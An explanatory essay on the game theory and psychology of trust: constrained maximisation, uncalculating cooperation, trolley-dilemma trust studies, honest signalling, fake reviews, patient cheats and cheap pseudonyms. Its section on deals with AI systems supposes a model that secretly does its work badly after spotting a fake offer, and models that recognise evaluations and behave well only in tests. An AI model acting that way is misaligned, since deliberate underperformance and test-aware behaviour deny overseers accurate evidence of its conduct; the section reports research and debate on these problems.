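An egoist might try to get the same benefits by pretending to be a cooperator, and Gauthier concedes that this may sometimes be the best policy. But other people may be too good at detecting the pretence, or it may be too hard to keep up, and then the surest way to be taken for a cooperator is to be one. Gauthier describes the decision to become a conditional cooperator as "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

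A scrupulous agent can follow the constrained maximiser's policy only where defecting means withholding a favour, because the policy also allows robbing a known thief.

### How well agents must recognise each other

*Morals by Agreement* assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. How accurate those judgments must be for constraint to be worthwhile depends on how many constrained agents there are.

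Suppose a share r of the population is constrained and everyone else is a calculator who always defects. They meet in random pairs and play the donation game, with both players deciding at the same time whether to give to the other. A constrained agent gives if she believes her partner is constrained too. She recognises a constrained partner with probability p, and mistakes a calculator for one with probability q.

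When two constrained agents meet, each gives with probability p, so each earns p(b − c) on average. When a constrained agent meets a calculator, she gives with probability q and gets nothing back. A calculator earns b whenever a constrained agent trusts him by mistake. The average payoffs are therefore

**constrained agent: rp(b − c) − (1 − r)qc**

**calculator: rqb**

Constrained agents earn more if

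**p/q > [rb + (1 − r)c] / [r(b − c)]**

With b = 3 and c = 1, the right side becomes 1 + 1/(2r). The table shows this value for two populations, along with the average payoffs for agents who recognise 80% of constrained partners and wrongly trust 20% of calculators. The ratio of these two rates is 4.

| Share of constrained agents | p/q must exceed | Constrained agent earns | Calculator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
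| 50% | 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 6 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

In the second population, an agent who trusts one calculator in five can't come out ahead even if she recognises every constrained partner. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, draws the same general conclusion that the fewer constrained maximisers there are, the more it matters that they recognise one another. Larger sacrifices also require better recognition. If half the drivers are constrained, the ratio must exceed 1.2 for the jump start and 9 for the tow.

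Gauthier expects would-be cooperators to get better at reading others and at making their own disposition known, because they gain so much from it. Agents who calculate whether to cheat have just as much reason to get better at hiding their disposition.

Franssen (1994) pointed out in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that one constrained agent may recognise the other without being recognised herself, in which case she gives and gets nothing in return. In the donation game these losses cancel out on average, because she is equally likely to receive without giving, but in other dilemmas they may not.

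Franssen also raised a more serious objection, that the argument may hold only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Such a person can treat r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r is the result of their choices. With a recognition ratio of 4, being constrained is advantageous only if more than a sixth of the others are constrained. A population of constrained agents can sustain itself, and so can a population of calculators. The argument explains why constrained agents would stay constrained, but not how a population of calculators would become constrained. Discriminators have the same difficulty under indirect reciprocity.

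### When the moment comes

Suppose a constrained agent has found a trusting partner who has already given. Why should the agent give in return, when she could keep c?

Darwall (2022) points out that Gauthier claims both that people do better if they accept a theory that tells them to keep mutually beneficial agreements and that this theory is therefore the correct account of rational action. Derek Parfit attacked this kind of inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a robber who threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, it could be rational to become a person who keeps her word but irrational to keep it on a particular occasion.

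For agents that compete on payoffs, much of this dispute is over whether to call each act of keeping one's word rational. If keeping one's word raises payoffs overall, the disposition will spread either way. But Parfit's point matters for an agent that reasons afresh at every choice. If it can abandon the disposition by reasoning once its partner has helped it, it never really had the disposition, and a perceptive partner would not have trusted it. The constraint has to be hard to remove, as a strong emotion or a settled habit can be.

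The argument also protects fewer people than ordinary morality does. Constraint benefits an agent only when his partners can detect a cheat and have something to offer. A swindler gains nothing by dealing honestly with a customer he is certain to fool, or with someone too weak to be useful to him, so it would make sense for him to exploit them both. This might be difficult if more perceptive partners notice how he treats others, but then the argument depends on reputation again.

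### Cooperating without looking

The disposition is easier to recognize if it shows in behavior that others can observe. In 2015, Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak proposed one such behavior, "cooperating without looking". In their model, a player can find out how much she would gain by defecting before she decides whether to cooperate. Her partner sees whether she looked and what she did, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

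Suppose Ruth runs Sam's market stall on Saturdays. The job is worth 10 euros a week more to her than her next best option. Each week it has a 10% chance of ending for an unrelated reason, so the job as a whole is worth 10/0.1 = 100 euros to her. Sam leaves a closed cash box at the stall. It usually holds 20 euros, but in one week out of 20 it holds 500. If Ruth takes the money, she loses the job and that week's pay.

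If she looks in the box first, she will leave the 20 euros alone because the job is worth more, but she will take the 500. She would be honest in 95% of weeks. Sam gains 10 euros in an honest week and loses 500 in a dishonest one, so employing her would lose him 15.50 euros a week on average.

If Ruth doesn't look, stealing would gain her an average of 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 500 = 44 euros, which is less than the job is worth. She then has no reason to steal, so Sam can employ her as long as he dismisses her the first time he sees her look.

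In general, let a be what the player gains from a round of cooperation and w the chance that the relationship survives to the next round. Let h be the share of rounds in which the temptation is high. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour, if

**a/(1 − w) ≥ (1 − h) × low temptation + h × high temptation**

A player who looks will cooperate every time only if the value of the relationship, a/(1 − w), is at least as large as the high temptation. Not looking therefore makes cooperation possible when that value is greater than the average temptation but less than the high one.

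| How often the box holds 500 euros | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 2% of weeks | Sam gains by employing Ruth even if she looks |
| Between 2% and 17% | Sam gains only if she doesn't look |
| More than 17% | Ruth would steal without looking |

Sam's threat to dismiss Ruth for looking must also be credible. If she looks but leaves the money, he has lost nothing yet, so he should dismiss her only if he expects her to keep looking.

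In the model, calculation is unprofitable even for a selfish agent. Ruth has no scruples and would take the 500 euros if she knew about them. A scrupulous agent in her place gives up nothing by leaving the box closed, because she wouldn't take the money anyway. But this works only if Sam can see whether his assistant looks. An assistant who can look secretly can also cheat secretly, keeping the job and taking the 500 euros when it comes.

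Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested the idea in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one experiment, people could check the exact cost of helping before deciding whether to help. In another, the researchers measured how long people considered the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Other players trusted uncalculating helpers more than those who had calculated, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

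### Whom people trust after a moral dilemma

Other psychologists have studied what people say about right and wrong, which is an easier sign to give. They often use the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they approve of the push because it saves more lives. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when the results are good, and they refuse to push. A deontologist who lives by her view is a scrupulous agent.

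*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies, some in several parts, with American online workers. Participants read another worker's answer to a dilemma and the reason for it, such as that killing is just wrong or that it is better to save five lives than one. In the first part, 195 participants rated a worker who refused to push one person to save five and a worker who would push. They rated the one who refused as more moral and more trustworthy, by about one standard deviation on each scale.

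In most of the later parts, participants were the senders in a trust game with such a worker. The table shows how much of their money they sent on average.

| Dilemma | Sent to someone who refuses to kill | Sent to someone who approves of killing |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 53% | 59% |
| Wounded soldier | 51% | 64% |

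In the footbridge game with real money, 144 participants each dealt with only one worker, so they had no comparison to hint at what the researchers expected. Participants whose worker refused to push expected to get back 28% of the money, while those whose worker approved of pushing expected 21%. When asked which kind of partner they preferred, 74% picked someone who refused.

The minority of participants who approved of pushing showed no preference for workers who agreed with them. In the version with imaginary money, they expected the worker who refused to push to return more money. This makes it less likely that participants, about 70% of whom were against pushing, just liked people who shared their view.

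In another study, with 292 participants, the workers also said whether they had found the decision easy or difficult. Participants judged a worker who approved of the push to be more moral if he said it had been a very difficult decision. This suggests they were looking for some reluctance to harm people. However, they didn't send him significantly more money.

### When rule-followers lose their advantage

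The preference for rule-followers was weaker in the lower rows of the table. In the trapdoor version, someone drops the stranger onto the tracks by pressing a button, without touching him. Participants still sent more to the worker who refused, but the gap was about half as large as in the footbridge game with imaginary money.

In the switch version, someone diverts the trolley onto another track, where it kills one worker instead of five. The death is a side effect, whereas on the footbridge the stranger's body stops the trolley. In the switch version, the difference in money sent was no longer statistically significant. Everett and colleagues then compared the two dilemmas in a larger experiment with 740 people. In the footbridge dilemma, 70% of participants preferred a partner who refused to sacrifice one person, while in the switch dilemma 64% preferred a partner who approved of the sacrifice.

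In the soldier's case, following the strict rule earned less trust. A wounded soldier is caught in a trap and begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. The commander can't free him but could kill him quickly. Participants entrusted more money to the worker who approved of the killing than to the one who said that killing is just wrong, although they rated the second worker as more moral.

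The soldier's wishes were not entirely clear in that version, so the researchers repeated the study with 454 people and had him ask explicitly to be killed or to be spared. Participants sent more to workers who would respect his request, whichever it was, and the workers' reasons for respecting it made no difference.

Everett and colleagues conclude that people trust someone who respects others' wishes and doesn't treat them as mere tools. People therefore don't reward inflexible rules for their own sake. Their trust still often favours an agent that refuses to cheat, since people rarely want to be cheated. It is less clear what happens when an agent's rule conflicts with what its partner wants, as when a friend asks an honest person for a false alibi.

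FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. They confirmed its main finding that people trust deontologists more than consequentialists in social dilemma games.

### Predictability, warmth and competence

A partner may prefer a rule-follower because he knows what to expect from her. Sam wants an assistant whose behaviour doesn't depend on what is in the box. Martin Harry Turpin and colleagues tested this explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *People want predictability in their moral partners* (2021). When they made consequentialists seem more predictable, participants no longer considered deontologists morally preferable. The effects also appeared outside the West, among the Dani, a traditional society in Papua.

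People must want more than predictability, because a reliable liar is predictable too. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) separated two parts of consequentialism. One is instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt someone for the greater good, as in the footbridge dilemma. The other is impartial beneficence, giving strangers' welfare as much weight as friends' and family's. A person can be impartial in this way without hurting anyone.

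In the first of four studies, 192 participants read about a woman who had to choose between helping a relative and helping a larger number of strangers. In one story, Janet could spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses after a flood. In the other, Susan had won $2,000 and could pay for her grandson's car repairs or for mosquito nets in poor countries. Participants rated the woman on scales from 1 to 7.

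| Rating | Helped the relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 |
| Competent | 6.05 | 5.77 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

The differences in warmth and loyalty were large, while the difference in competence could have been due to chance. Participants rated both women as equally moral. They preferred the woman who put family first when choosing a friend or spouse, but the impartial woman when choosing a political leader.

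Across four studies of 2,086 people, Everett and colleagues found that participants saw those who refused to harm one person for the sake of many as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them for a range of roles, and gave them more money in economic games. When the issue was impartiality rather than harm, the preference for non-consequentialists was weaker and applied mainly to close relationships.

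An agent that refuses to harm others may therefore gain trust in many kinds of relationship, but if it also refuses to favour its friends, it may lose some of that trust among the people closest to it. In the 2016 paper, Everett and colleagues note that people look for different qualities in different partners, such as warmth in a loved one and competence in a lawyer. They think it plausible that consequentialists have the advantage in some roles.

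### From trusted answers to an evolved advantage

Everett and colleagues suggest that partner choice may explain why people's moral intuitions are so often deontological. Evolution could have favoured these intuitions if people who expressed them found partners more easily. Everett and colleagues regard these judgements as a form of cooperating without looking.

The experiments support only part of this explanation. They show that people trust those who express certain judgements, but the paper leaves open whether those who express them are more trustworthy. The uncalculating helpers in the 2016 experiments by Jordan and colleagues were more trustworthy, but they had helped someone at a cost to themselves, while a worker who condemned the push gave up nothing.

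The explanation also requires the partners a person gains to be worth more than the opportunities she gives up by keeping to her rule. None of the trolley studies measured this. Participants sent small sums to strangers online, and we can't infer from their choices how many children or allies a person with strict scruples would have had in an ancestral community.

The comparison also differs from the one that matters most to a scrupulous agent, whose most dangerous rivals cheat for their own profit. The consequentialist on the footbridge kills one stranger to save five others and gains nothing. Everett and colleagues do cite evidence that people who approve of such sacrifices tend to be less averse to harming others in everyday situations where no greater good is at stake. If so, participants had some reason to be wary of them.

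The most serious difficulty is that anyone can say killing is wrong. If saying so attracts trust, calculators should say it too, until the statement no longer distinguishes them from people who mean it. Everett and colleagues consider two reasons this might not happen. One is that the judgement may reflect emotions that are hard to fake. People who reject harmful sacrifices show stronger physical signs of aversion to harm and score lower on antisocial traits. But participants in the trust games read only a typed answer, which gave them no sign of emotion.

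The other reason is the risk of looking like a hypocrite. Someone who preaches that lying is always wrong has no excuse if she is caught in a lie, while someone with a more flexible morality can argue that the lie was justified. Preaching a strict morality is therefore riskier for people who sometimes lie than for people who never do. In the accounting condition p × a × L > g, it raises L, the value a cheat loses once others find out. That could deter the phone seller's rival from cheating in sales where a buyer might trace the fault. In the four sales where p is zero, he can still cheat while claiming to be as strict as she is.

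## Faked signals and false reports

A claim of honesty is as cheap for the rival phone seller as for the scrupulous one, so buyers learn nothing from it. A signal distinguishes the two only if sending it is worthwhile for an honest agent and not for a cheat. Let v be what an agent gains by being believed, and let k be what it gives up to send the signal. Buyers can trust the signal if

**k for an honest agent < v < k for a cheat**

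Suppose buyers pay 200 euros more for a phone if they believe its battery is new. An honest seller promises to refund 300 euros if the battery fails within a year. New batteries fail 5% of the time, so the promise costs her an average of 15 euros per phone. Worn batteries fail 80% of the time, so the same promise would cost a rival who lies about worn batteries an average of 240 euros per phone. That is more than the 200 euros he gains by lying, so only the honest seller will make the promise.

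Suppose cheap software hides the wear, and only 30% of the buyers with worn batteries notice in time to claim a refund. The promise then costs the cheat an average of only 90 euros, so he makes it too. The honest seller can win back her customers' trust only by promising a larger refund.

| Worn batteries that lead to a claim | Refund must exceed | What this takes from the honest seller, per phone |
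|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 euros | 12.50 euros |
| 30% | 667 euros | 33 euros |
| 10% | 2,000 euros | 100 euros |
| 5% | no refund works | |

As a signal becomes easier to fake, honest agents therefore have to give up more to prove the same thing, well before the signal stops working. It fails completely once cheats can send it as easily as honest agents can. Gintis and colleagues (2001) found the same requirement in a model where agents signal their quality by doing something useful for their group. Honest signalling can be evolutionarily stable if low-quality agents have to give up sufficiently more to send the signal than high-quality agents do. It can also spread when few agents do it at first, as long as high-quality agents are neither too common nor too rare.

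However, a refund offer is evidence of the phone's quality, not the seller's character. Buyers would never claim a refund on the four sales a year that they couldn't trace, so the rival could promise any refund he liked.

### Frank's model of conscience

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) proposed that emotions can be evidence of a person's character. A blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who are known to blush when they lie have a great advantage where others need to trust them.

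In Frank's model, two agents can start a joint venture in which neither can detect or punish cheating. 鵜野 (2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review, works through the model with numbers. Two honest partners earn 3 each, and two cheats earn 2 each. If only one partner cheats, the cheat earns 4 and the honest partner earns 1. An agent can instead choose a limited venture that requires no trust and always pays 2.

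Everyone gives off involuntary signs of character, such as tone of voice and facial expression, which others read as a score. Honest agents score 3 on average and cheats score 2, but luck moves scores up or down by as much as 2 points. Anyone who scores above 4 must therefore be honest, while anyone who scores between 1 and 4 could be either. Since everyone wants a high-scoring partner, the highest scorers pair up with each other, then the next highest, and so on.

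An honest agent gains 1 by trusting an honest partner and loses 1 by trusting a cheat, so she trusts a partner only if he is more likely than not to be honest. When honest agents are rare, she accepts only people who score above 4. These few earn 3 and everyone else earns 2, so honesty spreads. When nearly everyone is honest, people accept almost any partner. The remaining cheats usually earn 4, so cheating spreads. The population settles at a mixture of honest agents and cheats. In Gauthier's argument, by contrast, constrained agents fall behind when they are rare, because they can't raise their standards to avoid risky partners.

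We can find the mixture by counting meetings. Let m be the chance that an honest agent enters a trusting venture with another honest agent, and n the chance that she enters one with a cheat. Compared with the safe option, she gains m − n on average. Each of her meetings with a cheat gives the cheat 2 more than the safe option. If honest agents make up a share h of the population, each cheat has hn/(1 − h) such meetings on average. The two types do equally well when

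**m − n = 2hn/(1 − h)**

which simplifies to

**n/(m + n) = (1 − h)/2**

The left side is the proportion of cheats among the partners whom honest agents trust, and 1 − h is the proportion of cheats in the population. So honest agents become more common when inspection more than halves the risk that a partner they trust is a cheat, and less common when it reduces that risk by less than half.

Frank then supposes that reading a partner's score takes effort, which lowers the inspector's earnings by C. Solving the model numerically, with bell-shaped scores that taper off 2 points from the average, gives these results.

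| Inspection | Stable share of honest agents | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 52% | 2.39 |
| C = 0.25 | 58% | 2.26 |
| C = 0.5 | 64% | 2.15 |
| Free, but average scores only half a point apart | 33% | 2.06 |

Honest agents are more common when inspection uses up more of an agent's payoff. With C at 0.25, an honest agent inspects and joins a partner only if the partner is at least 62.5% likely to be honest, instead of 50%. The higher standard excludes more cheats than honest agents, because cheats tend to have lower scores. 鵜野 reaches the same conclusion and places the honest share between 48% and 63% for this value of C. But everyone earns less, because inspection uses up part of the gain from cooperation and fewer agents cooperate. If C exceeds 1, even an agent who is sure to find an honest partner prefers the safe option, and honesty has no advantage.

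Honest agents do worse when inspection is less accurate. If cheats learn to close half of the gap between their average score and that of honest agents, the honest share falls from 52% to 33%, and cooperation adds almost nothing to what people could earn safely. If they close the whole gap, scores no longer distinguish the two, and a cheat earns more than an honest agent whenever people trust each other. Frank's argument needs signs that cheats can't easily copy. A blush may be one, but an agent that can choose its own tone and expression gives off no such signs.

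A later model, in *Preferences and Cooperation* (Harris 2018), casts doubt on whether honesty can get started this way. The model's reciprocators value mutual cooperation beyond its material benefit, so they are willing to pay too much for inspection. If inspection is cheap and cooperation brings only a modest benefit, reciprocators can't spread from a small initial share, however low the price. Frank's honest agents avoid this problem because they inspect only when it raises their earnings.

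In Harris's model, people take the trouble to inspect others only when reciprocators are neither rare nor very common. Inspection helps reciprocators find each other when they are few and spot non-reciprocators when they are many. A patient impostor would therefore do best by waiting until people have stopped checking.

According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Frank argued in 1988 that scrutiny should increase with the harm that cheats do. By the same reasoning, cheats should put more effort into deception as the gains from it increase. Both sides could then keep working to improve without either gaining an advantage, or one could pull ahead.

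### False testimony

Most people rely on what others tell them about a stranger, and those others may have reasons to lie. Samu and Takács (2021) tested two safeguards with 234 students in Budapest, in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*. The students played prisoner's dilemmas and sent each other a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player. They also privately rated how much they trusted one another. A player's pay rose or fell depending on how her average rating compared with those of five rivals, so she could profit by smearing them.

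In one version of the game, players could ask for a second opinion about a person. In another, they could send gossip back to whoever had gossiped to them, which was meant to imitate how gossip strengthens friendships. Neither safeguard increased cooperation. Players cooperated 41.8% of the time without either, 40.3% when they could return gossip and 30.9% when they could ask for a second opinion.

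Players smeared their rivals. Second opinions curbed this when ratings had little effect on pay, but not when the effect was large. Second opinions also often contradicted the first, and players gave less praise. Average trust was 37.5 out of 100 with second opinions, compared with 47.9 without safeguards. Each version ran in only four sessions, so some of the difference in cooperation may come from who happened to be in each group.

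Even so, the reputations were useful. Players who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation, and a sad face from someone with a bad reputation did little damage. But players in the experiment had only a weak reason to lie. Judging by the average effect of a sad face, a successful smear raised the sender's pay by one or two forints at most, while each dilemma was worth up to 2,000. A trader who can take a competitor's customers by lying about her has much more to gain.

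*Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* measured lying among players who wanted leaders to pick them for a team. The players, 160 students in Valencia, chose from ready-made messages such as "I know that Febe cooperates" or "Someone told me that Febe does not cooperate". The researchers compared each message with what the sender had seen or heard.

| Message | True | False | Sender had no such information |
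|---|---|---|---|
| "I know that…" | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| "Someone told me that…" | 56% | 39% | 5% |

Liars seem to have preferred hearsay, which makes them harder to blame. The researchers counted someone as cooperative if he contributed more than the rest of his group on average. A sender may have had a stricter standard, so a false message was not necessarily a lie.

Generous players sent more truthful messages in the treatment where only the team that contributed more in the final game got paid for it. When both teams got paid, generosity and truthfulness were only weakly related. Generous players have a reason to keep gossip accurate because leaders use it to find them, while free-riders benefit if nobody knows what to believe. The paper also cites a simulation in which partner choice drove out defectors even though half the population were cheats and messages were unreliable.

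Online shops collect reviews from thousands of strangers, and sellers can buy fake ones. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), the economists Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio found private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to review products on Amazon, then followed the products' ratings and sales. Ratings rose while sellers were buying reviews, but the rise was short-lived. The economists used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that manipulated ratings substantially increased sales.

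After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that fake reviews mostly promoted poor products. They might have done little harm if good new products had used them to get noticed, much like advertising. A bad seller can buy five-star reviews for much the same price as a good seller can, so the rating is not a reliable signal. Honest sellers who refuse to buy reviews must then compete with inflated ratings.

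### The patient cheat

Even a perfectly accurate record can mislead. Unlike the selective cheat, who avoids getting caught, a patient cheat deals honestly for years, then cheats once when the prize is large enough to be worth losing his good name.

The accounting condition shows when he will do it. If G is the prize, he cheats when

**G > p × a × L**

The phone seller's rival has a good name worth L = 1,500 euros to him. A school pays him 6,000 euros in advance for a batch of phones. If he keeps the money without delivering, the school is certain to notice (p = 1), and the chance that the bad record sticks to him is a = 0.8. His expected loss is therefore 1,200 euros, so he keeps the 6,000. He would have delivered an order worth 1,000 euros, because that is less than the expected loss.

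A longer record can make him safer to deal with, because a good name that brings in more business is worth more to him. But it also attracts larger orders, so customers are safer only if L grows faster than the sums they entrust to him. If he is about to retire, L is close to zero and almost any gain is enough to tempt him to cheat.

Buyers can't use a clean record to tell a patient cheat from a scrupulous seller, because both behave identically in small deals, even over a thousand of them. Suppose a school is considering a large order, and would gain 600 euros from an honest delivery but lose 6,000 if the seller kept the money. It should order only if fewer than one in eleven sellers with clean records are patient cheats. If one in eight is, the school should not pay any of them in advance, and the seven out of eight who would have delivered lose the order because others with the same record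 might cheat.

Customers can protect themselves by keeping each payment below p × a × L, for example by paying in instalments, or by leaving the money with a third party until the goods arrive. Both arrangements let a scrupulous seller win large orders, but they work equally well with a patient cheat, so they don't reward the scrupulous seller for being trustworthy.

### Honest offers to AI systems

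Some researchers have proposed that AI companies offer deals to models whose goals may differ from their developers'. A company might pay a model for revealing its goals or for working honestly. The model would have to decide whether to trust the company.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategy stealing argument against ai dealmaking* (2025), argues that it shouldn't. In the post's example, a company promises a model shares in the business if a panel finds, ten years later, that it followed instructions. A colleague suggests faking the contract, since the company controls what the model sees. The argument has four premises:

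1. For every honest offer, there is a deceptive one that the AI can't tell apart from it.
2. The AI will therefore behave the same way under both.
3. The deceptive offer is cheaper, because the company never pays.
4. If two strategies lead to the same behaviour, the company should choose the cheaper one.

A rational company would therefore never make an honest offer. An AI that understands this will ignore all offers, so deceptive ones won't work either. But if fake offers achieve nothing, a company that wants the AI's help has good reason to spend money on making its honesty verifiable.

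Commenters on the post question whether deception is so easy and cheap. A model may ask for evidence that is hard to fabricate, such as the involvement of a particular outsider whose writing style it knows. One commenter cites the system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which an oddly placed "the" was enough to make the model suspect that a scenario was staged. If the model sees through a fake offer, it might secretly do its work badly, which could cost the company more than paying it. Future models might also learn how the company had treated earlier ones.

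Another reply is that a company can build credibility by keeping its word in repeated deals. But if the early deals are small and the relationship is likely to end soon after the stakes become large, the company is in the position of the patient cheat, and its credibility may not be worth much.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that doubt also affects honest deals, because a company has to offer better terms to make up for the perceived risk that it won't keep its promise. If a model gives an offer a one in four chance of being genuine, the company would have to promise four times as much as it would if the model were certain.

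Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests three ways to make offers more believable. Companies could stop staging fake deals in experiments, compensate models harmed by a deception, and use a certain string of text only to mark true statements. They would block outsiders from using the string so that a liar couldn't copy it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) adds logs, quarterly reviews and protection for whistleblowers. It acknowledges that a company could fake the public record of these measures, but says it is plausible that advanced models could spot the fabrication or would think it unlikely.

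Keeping a promise is more convincing than announcing a policy. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases with a donation to causes of its choice. It accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. However, offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering the chance to take its objections to Fish.

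People face the same problem in reverse when they judge an AI by its conduct in tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. A model that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently elsewhere, like the students who helped only when their scores were public. Suppose one model in ten would misbehave whenever it failed to recognise a test. If such models recognise half of all tests, independently each time, ten clean results practically rule them out. If they recognise 95%, ten clean results only reduce the chance that a model is bad from 10% to about 6%.

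## Discarded and multiplied identities

A bad record harms a cheat only while he keeps the name attached to it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the group found out she was lying, she moved on to others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS.

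In the accounting condition p × a × L > g, a is the chance that a bad record stays attached to the cheat. Someone who can open a new account for free can reduce a to zero. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation is still possible when people can do this.

### What newcomers have to pay

In one model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round and play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so two cooperators earn 1 each. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

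If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. This rule fails if players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with them as they would with anyone else.

Newcomers therefore have to do worse than established players, whom Friedman and Resnick call veterans. Under their rule, "paying your dues", players in good standing cooperate, except that a veteran who meets a newcomer defects with probability q while the newcomer still cooperates. The average payoffs per round are

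**newcomer: 1 − 2q(1 − α)**

**veteran: 1 + qα**

A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, and her payoff drops from 1 to −1 if the veteran collects dues. A veteran meets a newcomer with probability α and earns 2 instead of 1 when he collects. The gap between their expected payoffs is q(2 − α).

A veteran who cheats gains 1. If he is still playing in the next round, which has probability 1 − α, he has to start again as a newcomer and loses the gap once. Cheating doesn't pay if

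**(1 − α) × q(2 − α) ≥ 1**

More generally, the dues must be at least g/δ, where g is the gain from cheating and δ, the discount factor, is the chance of playing another round. The table shows the smallest dues that deter cheating when nobody makes mistakes.

| Share of players leaving each round | Chance that a veteran collects (q) | Newcomer earns | Veteran earns | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
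| 1% | 0.51 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.58 | −0.05 | 1.06 | 0.947 |
| 20% | 0.69 | −0.11 | 1.14 | 0.889 |

Without dues, everyone would earn 1. Free names therefore leave most of the benefits of cooperation intact if people stay long enough. The loss comes from newcomers' first round.

Dues have to be larger when cheating often goes unnoticed. Suppose the phone seller's rival can gain 200 euros by cheating on a sale, with a 0.4 chance of ruining his name, and has a 0.9 chance of still being in business afterwards. To deter him, a new account must earn him at least 200/(0.4 × 0.9) = 556 euros less than an established one. The scrupulous seller has to take the same loss when she starts out, even though she was never going to cheat, but she takes it only once.

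A veteran who lets a newcomer off when dues are owed also breaks the rule and loses her own good standing, so an agent who refuses on principle to take advantage of newcomers would have to start over repeatedly. But dues can take milder forms than defection. Friedman and Resnick suggest that new sellers on the auction site eBay may have to accept lower prices, and they cite a study of online trading in cards for the game Magic, where the trader without a reputation had to send his card first. A veteran can insist on either arrangement without cheating.

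### Why no other rule does much better

It seems unfair to mistreat newcomers who have done nothing wrong, and in theory players can avoid it. They could, for example, all agree to defect forever as soon as anyone cheats. If enough of them expect to stay, this threat deters everyone from cheating, and newcomers can be trusted from the start. But then one mistake, or one malicious player, ends cooperation for everybody.

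A less drastic rule would collect dues from newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. This helps in a small group that rarely makes mistakes. But with 1,000 players who each slip 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without apparent cheating, so newcomers almost always owe dues.

Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but unavoidable, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than paying dues, in which veterans take advantage of newcomers. Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers, on average, that nobody gains by cheating and coming back under a new name. Paying dues is the most efficient way to create this gap. Compared with mutual cooperation, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the gap widens by 3 while the pair loses only 1 in total. If both defected, the pair would lose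 2 and the gap would not widen. Starting newcomers on small deals is also less efficient, because nobody receives the value they miss out on.

### Entry fees and names issued only once

An entry fee is a more direct form of dues. If the site shares the fees among its members, a player who keeps one name gets back what she paid, on average. But sharing the fees gives people a reason to stay after they lose interest, and those who expect to leave early won't recover their money.

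Fees that the site keeps may exclude people who can't afford them. Friedman and Resnick consider rich and poor players, with a tenth of each leaving after every round. A lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 to either kind of player. A poor player counts each unit of money as 1, while a rich one counts it as 0.01. To stop a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, the fee has to be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111. Poor players would pay at most 10, which a rich player counts as only 0.1, so he would pay it again after every fraud.

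Their other remedy is a name that each person can get only once in a given setting, such as a family of support groups. Participants trust people who use these names and defect against people who use ordinary ones, so everyone has a reason to use them. Newcomers no longer have to accept bad treatment before they are trusted, because a person with such a name can't come back under a second one.

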